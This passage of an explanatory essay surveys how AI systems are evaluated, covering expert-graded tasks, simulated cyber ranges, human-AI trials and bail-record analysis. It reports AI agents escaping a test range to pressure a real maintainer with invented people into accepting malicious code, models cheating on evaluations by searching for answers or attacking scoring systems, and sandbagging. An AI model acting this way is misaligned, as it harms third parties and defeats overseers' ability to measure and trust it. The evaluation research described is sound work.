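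The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement like this pulls a win rate towards 50%, so a model that is clearly worse than the experts will look closer to them than it is. The blinding was also slightly imperfect, because some models have a recognisable style and the answers from xAI's Grok occasionally included its name.

A win rate shows how often a model's work is worse, but not how much worse. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked a new set of experts to sort a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables by severity. "Catastrophic" meant that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis, recommended fraud or insulted a customer.

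| Verdict on work that had lost to the human expert's | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% |
| Bad and unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Acceptable but weaker than the expert's | 48% |
| Better than the expert's after all | 23% |

If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then catastrophic losses made up about 1.8% of its deliverables, or roughly one in 55. That rate would be alarming for prescriptions. The figure is rough because the category includes both rudeness and physical harm, and nobody rated the winning deliverables for hidden dangers. Nobody rated the human experts' failures in the same way either, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 failed catastrophically more often than they did.

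The severity figures matter for the paper's cost estimates, which, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. An expert's work on a task cost $361 on average. Having GPT-5 try once, with an expert checking the result and redoing it if necessary, reduced that cost by a factor of 1.18, saving about $55 per task. If the checking expert missed one catastrophic mistake in 1,000 tasks, and it cost more than $55,000 to put right, the losses would exceed the savings.

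GDPval leaves out work that depends on personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and a prescription renewal may involve all of these. GDPval also gives the model the full context at the start. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out where to look and what was wanted.

### Simulated consultations

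A test can also require a model to gather the facts by asking questions. Google built AMIE, a language-model system for diagnostic conversations, and tested it in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios drawn from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, an actor held one consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, both by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the 20 primary care physicians. Specialist physicians who judged the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

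This design tests whether a system asks for missing context, which HealthBench found systems do unreliably. An actor can mention a pregnancy only if asked, and a system that never asks will then approve the wrong drug. The system and the people it is compared with also face the same patient with the same information, so the comparison is fairer than most.

But the physicians were consulting by typed text, which few of them use with patients. They couldn't examine anyone or hear a hesitation, and they were competing with software that produces long, courteous text almost instantly. The study is good evidence that AMIE was better at typed consultations with actors. It is much less clear how much of that lead would remain in a clinic, since real patients contradict themselves, have several conditions at once, or turn out to have nothing wrong with them.

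### A simulated network attack

Computer networks are easier to imitate than patients, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on attacks against networks it builds for the purpose. In the simpler tasks, a model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting one or two weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and no model had completed any of them before April 2025.

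A real attack chains many such weaknesses together. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, using up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

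Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

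Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, a model would succeed three or more times only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65% it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The interval for 6 successes is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. AISI has other reasons to think the newer version is stronger. For example, it completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed that range.

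For an attack, though, the lower end of the interval may be worrying enough, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a prescriber has to be right nearly every time. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. Even at 7%, they give about a 30% chance. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anybody, which is true on AISI's range because it has no defenders or defensive software. There is also no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that its chances against well-defended ones are unknown.

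Tests on harder targets support that caution. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven top-tier challenges, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out. Seven failures, though, rule out only success rates above about 35% on similar targets, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

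### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests during testing, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it does this to measure a model's maximum capability. Developers usually sell the models with these filters on, so AISI's results don't describe what a member of the public can get from the models.

Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of attack tasks with its filters off, and the public product blocks nine in ten requests regardless of difficulty. The product then scores 6% on the same tasks. A company that wants to know what an ordinary customer could do with the product needs the 6% figure, while a government planning for a stolen model, a failed filter or a customer with special access needs the 60% figure.

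The system cards that developers publish with new models often mix these two questions. For example, OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra classes the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level in the company's own scheme for dangerous capabilities, on the grounds that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". This describes what the model can do under favourable conditions. Only a test of the released product with its safeguards on could show whether a subscriber can do the same.

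Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have similar scores with and without safeguards, because users can remove refusal training and developers can't impose a filter on copies running on other people's computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two such models and found that safeguards barely interfered. It placed the models' cyber skills four to seven months behind those of the closed models. The score without safeguards is therefore a fair guide to what a determined user can already obtain from an open-weight model.

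Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a network challenge 122 times across seven models, with filters off and internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some tasks were set up incorrectly, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve them within the rules, but agents also went outside the simulation when the task was set up correctly.

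A constructed task avoids real consequences only if the tester keeps the system inside it. Access to the open internet made the test more realistic but also gave the agents a way to reach real people. The incident is better evidence about propensity than about capability, because AISI was testing whether the agents could break into a network and learned what they would do when they got stuck.

### How the set-up moves the score

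Even with the same safeguards, two testers can get very different scores from one model if they differ in elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Elicitation covers the instructions, tools, computing budget and harness, which is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions.

Instructions alone can change a model's score considerably. Before Patwardhan and colleagues improved their prompt, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them eliminated the squares and, together with other general advice, raised the win rate by five percentage points. The new prompt taught the model nothing about accountancy or nursing, so the earlier score had understated what it could already do.

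The computing budget can matter far more. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave models different numbers of tokens for the same tasks. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's simpler cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about two hours to 14. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer.

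On HealthBench, by contrast, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit, and a model writing medical advice has nothing comparable to check against. METR (2026) concludes in a July note on metrics that testers can report the score alone if more spending hardly changes it, but need a metric that accounts for spending if the score changes a lot.

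GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a score. The benchmark consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. On the day Astra launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online analysis of the launch, also notes this gap.

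The score from the standard harness is the better basis for comparing Astra with a rival, since neither gets special tools. The higher score is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. A hospital choosing a renewal system would want the second kind of score for every product it is considering, each tested with the software the hospital would buy.

Results also depend on scoring rules. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task it completes half the time) and found that the model often cheated. Depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The model might or might not have solved those tasks honestly, so counting the runs as failures can make the estimate too low, and counting them as successes can make it too high. Leaving them out assumes that the model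 cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do, which seems unlikely. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

### Scores that are too low

If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more. A score obtained with a crude harness or a hasty prompt is also a lower bound. For example, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

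A test can also be too easy to find the limit of a model's ability. By mid-2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest simple cyber tasks on every attempt, though the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. These results show that the model can do tasks of this kind that take an expert up to 12 hours, but not where it would start to fail.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This doesn't show that any particular low score is false, but it makes failing a test weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, especially when training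 discourages the act. Better prompts and bigger budgets may not help, because they bring out a model's full ability only if it is trying to succeed. In its evaluation research, AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

### Scores that are too high

Contamination is the oldest problem with these tests. If test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data. Security tests are especially prone to contamination because researchers publish the details of old software flaws so that people can fix them. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of such flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without the historical flaws. The new flaws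 may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop, but 39% is still a better guide to how the model would do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

Cheating also inflates a score, by letting a model reach the answer without the skill the task is supposed to require. AISI counts any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating, whatever the reason for it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did this the most. Others attacked the computer running the test or probed the scoring software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training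 matter more than raw ability.

Asking the model afterwards is a weak check on cheating. When AISI did so, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts behind its published results, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated them, though they can't guarantee it. The American government's testing body, CAISI, has built a tool to search its old transcripts for the same behaviour. A successful cheat can still demonstrate skill. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the set task, but it has also shown that it can break into a computer system, which is a concern for anyone assessing the danger of cyberattacks.

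Scores are most often inflated because the task is easier than the real act it represents. GDPval spells out the whole job in the request, AMIE's patients answered from a script, and nobody defends AISI's network. Even without cheating or contamination, a score can overstate what would happen outside the test.

Both errors can occur in the same test, in opposite directions. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so 3 in 10 probably understates its success rate on this range, though it probably overstates the rate against a company with a competent security team. The first error is cheap to reduce with longer runs, since AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. Reducing the second requires a different test, and AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

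## Experiments that give people access to AI

Constructed tasks test the system alone, but a clinic that buys a renewal system will usually have a clinician read its advice and decide. Good advice can still lead to a bad decision if the clinician ignores it, misreads it or asks the wrong question. Researchers measure how well people do with AI by randomly assigning some of them access to it and comparing their results with those of people without it.

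### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

In the fullest version of the experiment, one group of clinicians decides renewals with its usual resources, a second group decides the same renewals with access to an AI tool, and the tool decides them alone. Scorers then mark all the decisions without knowing who or what made them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists every pairing of these conditions as a common comparison in clinical trials.

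The experiment yields three quantities. AI-alone performance is the score of the tool's own decisions. The access effect is the difference in scores between clinicians with access and clinicians without it, whether or not those with access open the tool. The use effect is the change in scores among clinicians who use the tool because the trial gave them access, and estimating it takes an extra calculation.

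*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which some physicians wrote discharge documents from scratch and others edited drafts from a language model. The same drafts, unedited, served as the AI-alone condition, so comparing them with the edited versions shows what the physicians' editing changed. Only 17 physicians completed the trial, and the patient records were simulated.

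Some experiments randomise cases instead of people, including one in a Dane County court and METR's trial with software developers. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which makes small effects easier to detect. However, what they learn from the AI on one case may carry over to the next.

### Correcting for people who don't use the AI

Suppose a health service gives half its clinicians a renewal tool at random. Clinicians without access make errors in 12% of renewals, and clinicians with access in 8%, so the access effect is 4 points. But only 40% of the clinicians with access use the tool. If it changes nothing for the other 60%, the users must account for the whole drop:

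use effect = access effect ÷ difference in uptake = 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points

The formula divides by the difference in uptake because people without access may find AI elsewhere. If 10% of the clinicians without access used a similar tool on their phones, the difference in uptake would be 30 points, and the same 4-point access effect would imply a use effect of about 13 points.

It is tempting to skip this calculation and compare users with non-users among the clinicians who have access. These invented error rates, which produce the same totals, show what goes wrong:

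| Clinicians | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool (40%) | 15% | 5% |
| Would not use it (60%) | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 12% | 8% |

Among clinicians with access, those who use the tool make errors in 5% of renewals and those who don't make errors in 10%. This 5-point gap is half the true effect, because the clinicians who took up the tool were making more errors to begin with. If the most careful clinicians had been the keenest to use it, the comparison would have overstated the benefit.

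The correction depends on four assumptions. The first is random assignment, so that the two groups would have had the same error rate without the tool. The second is that access affects errors only through use of the tool. Suppose the clinicians with access also attended a training day that cut the whole group's error rate by 1 point. Only 3 of the 4 points would then come from the tool, and the effect of using it would be 7.5 points instead of 10. The third is that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, for example by using AI only when the trial withholds it. The fourth is that the groups don't influence each other, as they would if a clinician with the tool advised a colleague without it.

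Dividing by uptake magnifies the uncertainty too. If the 95% interval for the access effect runs from 1 to 7 points, the interval for the use effect runs from about 2.5 to 17.5. The 10-point estimate applies only to the clinicians who took up the tool. Those who ignored it might gain less if a manager made them use it.

Even a perfect estimate of the use effect doesn't measure AI-alone performance. In the table, clinicians who use the tool make errors in 5% of renewals. The tool alone might make errors in 2%, with clinicians adding more by overruling good advice, or it might make errors in 12%, with clinicians catching most of them. The use effect is 10 points in both cases, so researchers have to score the tool's own decisions to tell which is true.

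### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an influential early trial, found that GPT-4 scored much higher alone than physicians did with access to it. In late 2023, the researchers randomly gave 25 of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 on top of their usual reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence on each side and for sensible next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

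Low uptake can't explain this. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model, so the effect of using it was also about 2 points. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might help. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

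The comparison also favoured the model in some ways. The researchers refined its prompt in advance, whereas nine of the 25 physicians with access had used ChatGPT at most once before. The grading scheme rewarded full lists of evidence, which a model can write in seconds but a physician has to type under a time limit. The model's 16-point lead is also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because its score came from three runs on six cases.

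Later trials had more encouraging results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and took about two minutes longer per case. To follow up on the prompting explanation, *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working alongside a physician.

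Medical students gained far more than physicians. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomised 68 students. Those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, 85% of students with the model found the right answer and none in the control group did. The cases differed from those in the physicians' trials, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a user who knows less has more to gain from the same advice. The effect of access therefore depends on the kind of user as well as the system.

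Patients may be the hardest users to help, because they don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study in which about 1,300 members of the public used language models for medical decisions, and compared how the models did alone with how people did using them. According to a summary from the publisher, Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Bean and colleagues concluded that current models weren't ready for direct patient care, because pairing them with people creates problems that benchmarks and simulated conversations don't predict.

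When a study compares a model alone with a model and a user, the model's score alone depends on how the tester asks the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on judging how urgently a patient should seek care. The models were right 63.6% of the time in a constrained format and 70.1% in a more natural one. A gap of a few points between a model alone and a model with a user may therefore come from the question format.

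### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Goh and colleagues could only speculate about why physicians failed to benefit. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to find out. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI's estimate was based only on the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference standard.

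The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the reference standard by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. It did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

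To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources of evidence correctly. Their model is:

log(final odds of disease) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that adds to what the radiologist already knows. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of disease are 3 to 1, or 75%, and the AI provides new evidence that multiplies the odds by three. The odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist who gives that evidence half the correct weight (b = 0.5) will reach only about 84%.

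Underweighting like this wastes good advice, but it can't make decisions worse on average, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it isn't. If the estimate is based on the same shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will go to 90%, or to 84% with the reduced weight. The model that best fitted the data included both mistakes.

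Ideally combining the radiologists' own judgment with the AI's estimates would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, so the radiologists had information that the AI's estimates didn't reflect. But the radiologists combined the two badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases would therefore be better decided by the AI alone or by a radiologist who couldn't see its estimate, and few by a radiologist with the AI's help.

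The AI in this experiment was an academic image classifier from 2019, and the radiologists' decisions affected no patients. But the radiologists were as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the scans, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. The reference standard also relied on clinical history that the AI didn't have, which, if anything, put the AI at a disadvantage.

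### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some dangerous acts require skill, and experiments can measure how much AI helps people who lack it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models.

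Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. Access might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6 (the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

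The researchers also measured partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step than people without it. In growing cells, the easiest of the later tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to analyze all the tasks together, and they estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

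Uptake was also hard to define in this trial. Some participants with access barely used the models, while others used as many as 1.4 million tokens. No obvious amount of use makes someone a user, so dividing the effect of access by uptake wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of the effect of use. Heavier users weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

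Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also reported results for participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, the success rate for growing cells was 79.7% with access to AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of using AI, because attending a session is different from using a model. It also loses some of the protection of random assignment, since frustration or success with the AI might have affected who kept attending.

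Researchers can't measure how well a language model performs this act alone, because it can't handle a pipette. They can when the work is done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology problems. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, the novices with AI did better than the experts, who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were often what limited the results. In the laboratory, much of the difficulty lay in physical work that the models could only describe.

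### Combinations across hundreds of experiments

The loss that Goh and colleagues found when physicians used a strong model is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems can be averaged. On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

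Most of those systems predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative models, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of human and AI alone, with a g of −0.35. A trial that compares only people with and without AI can therefore show a clear benefit even when the AI would do better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with an AI-alone score, so most of these experiments couldn't have detected this.

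Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because whichever of the two, person or AI, scored higher alone probably did so partly by luck. The average is also a poor guide to any one application, because about 94% of the variation in these comparisons reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the pooled results mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though nobody had randomised how the task was divided across the studies.

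For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis agrees with the earlier one, which people carried out on almost entirely different studies, and this gives some reassurance that its results are reliable.

### When a human check hides skill and when it supplies it

Many rules require a person to approve an AI's decision. The person can improve on the AI by correcting its mistakes, or make things worse by overruling it when it is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, o is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrules, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right, then:

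accuracy after the check = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

These numbers can be calculated from an experiment with 46 skin doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had each doctor answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, but the paper's counts imply that the AI's own answer was right in 644 of those decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors (c = 34%) and ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right (o = 10%). Judging the AI by the doctors' final decisions would therefore underestimate its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

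With c at 34%, the check would have improved accuracy only if the doctors had overruled fewer than 5% of the AI's correct answers. This limit falls as the system gets better. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the doctors still caught a third of its errors, the check would improve accuracy only if they overruled fewer than about one correct answer in 300. Human checking that improves a weak system's results can therefore obscure how capable a strong system is, even if the people doing the checking are just as good as before.

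These sums treat every error as equally bad. The check would still have been worthwhile if the 31 errors the doctors caught would have done, on average, more than about twice as much harm as the 67 they introduced. That could easily be true for blood thinners, where one dangerous dose outweighs many needless referrals.

The sources made the doctors trust the AI more, sometimes when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. A system that presents bad advice persuasively can therefore make the person reviewing it less likely to catch the error.

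In other acts the person provides something that the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had a clinical history that the AI couldn't see, and the novices in the biology laboratory could do the physical work. In such cases the final result overstates what the AI could do alone. A clinic that saw good results from a supervised renewal system couldn't assume that they would continue without the supervising clinician, who might have been phoning patients about missing test results. To find out, the clinic would have to record the system's proposal before the clinician intervened.

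### Old models, small samples and written cases

Models change faster than a trial can be planned, run and published. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial used GPT-4, and even the biology trial, which added new models as they came out, ended in August 2025. The skin doctors in the 2026 experiment saw answers from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, although GPT-5 was the most accurate of the five models the paper tested. The AI-alone scores from these trials are therefore outdated estimates of current capability. People's difficulty in using good advice may last longer, since the meta-analyses found it with both older and newer systems. But a more capable model could reduce that difficulty by giving clearer explanations, or increase it by being harder to check.

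Small trials can detect only large effects. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial that recruited Chinese physicians in January 2026 and needed 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in diagnostic scores. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 4-point difference would take 16 times as many people, about 560 in each group. Giving each physician more cases helps less than it might seem, because answers from the same physician tend to be similar.

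Experiments with newer models haven't used more realistic cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested a recent reasoning model with 97 participants, but it used written kidney cases in which someone had already assembled the relevant facts.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in Kenya. It involved 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half, chosen at random, had a language model in their record system that commented automatically as they typed. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty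 interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the AI.

The comments appeared automatically, so everyone with access was in some sense a user, but not everyone took the advice. In a sample of 1,000 consultations where the model had raised a serious alert, clinicians followed its advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. Counting only full compliance as use would make the estimated effect of use about four times as large as counting both full and partial compliance. It would also violate the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use, since advice that a clinician partly follows can still change what happens to the patient.

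Experts judged 92% of the advice in those 1,000 cases to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and thought that the clinicians' response to it was unjustified in 72%. Patients may therefore have benefited less than they could have from the model's advice. Any missed benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients if the clinicians had followed the advice. Even the effect of giving clinicians access to the model is difficult to measure when serious harm is rare. Six of the more than 9,000 patients died and 27 went to hospital, and simulations based on the early results indicated that detecting a modest difference in such events would require over 100,000 patients.

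## Scoring AI on past cases and in silent trials

A trial big enough to detect rare harms is expensive and exposes patients to the system's mistakes. But courts and hospitals already hold records of many thousands of decisions and what happened afterwards. A tester can give a system the information that the judge or doctor had, record what it would have decided, and compare that with the outcome. As with constructed tasks, the system never acts, so the test doesn't depend on whether the system is permitted or used. The comparison is difficult because each outcome depends partly on what the judge or doctor decided at the time.

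### Bail and the selective labels problem

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for the hearing and whether they were arrested again, but it has no such record for defendants who were detained. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the human decision determines which cases have an outcome to score the AI against.

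Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 100 people the judge released and release 100 the judge detained. Court records show that 30 people in the first group went on to offend, so the algorithm would have prevented those offences. There is no such record for the second group, because the judge detained them. Anywhere from none to all 100 of them might have offended if released, so the algorithm's net effect lies between 30 fewer offenders and 70 more.

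*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in small loans. D'Amour consulted for a lender that wanted to test an algorithm on its loan officers' past decisions. He could check the algorithm where it was stricter than the officers, because those borrowers had received loans and repaid or defaulted. Where it was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment record to check it against.

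Judges may have detained some defendants because of something the record omits, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so detained defendants might have offended more often than released ones with similar records. An analyst who assumes the two groups would behave alike can therefore misjudge the algorithm. In the bail example, if 15% of released defendants with similar records offended, the analyst would expect 15 offenders among the 100 and credit the algorithm with a net reduction of 15. If 40 of the 100 would actually have offended, the algorithm would have caused a net increase of 10. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that ignoring such unrecorded information makes evaluations of predictive algorithms misleading.

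### The contraction method

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses those differences to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Its method, called contraction, starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, whose records contain the most outcomes, and has the algorithm choose which of those defendants it would have jailed.

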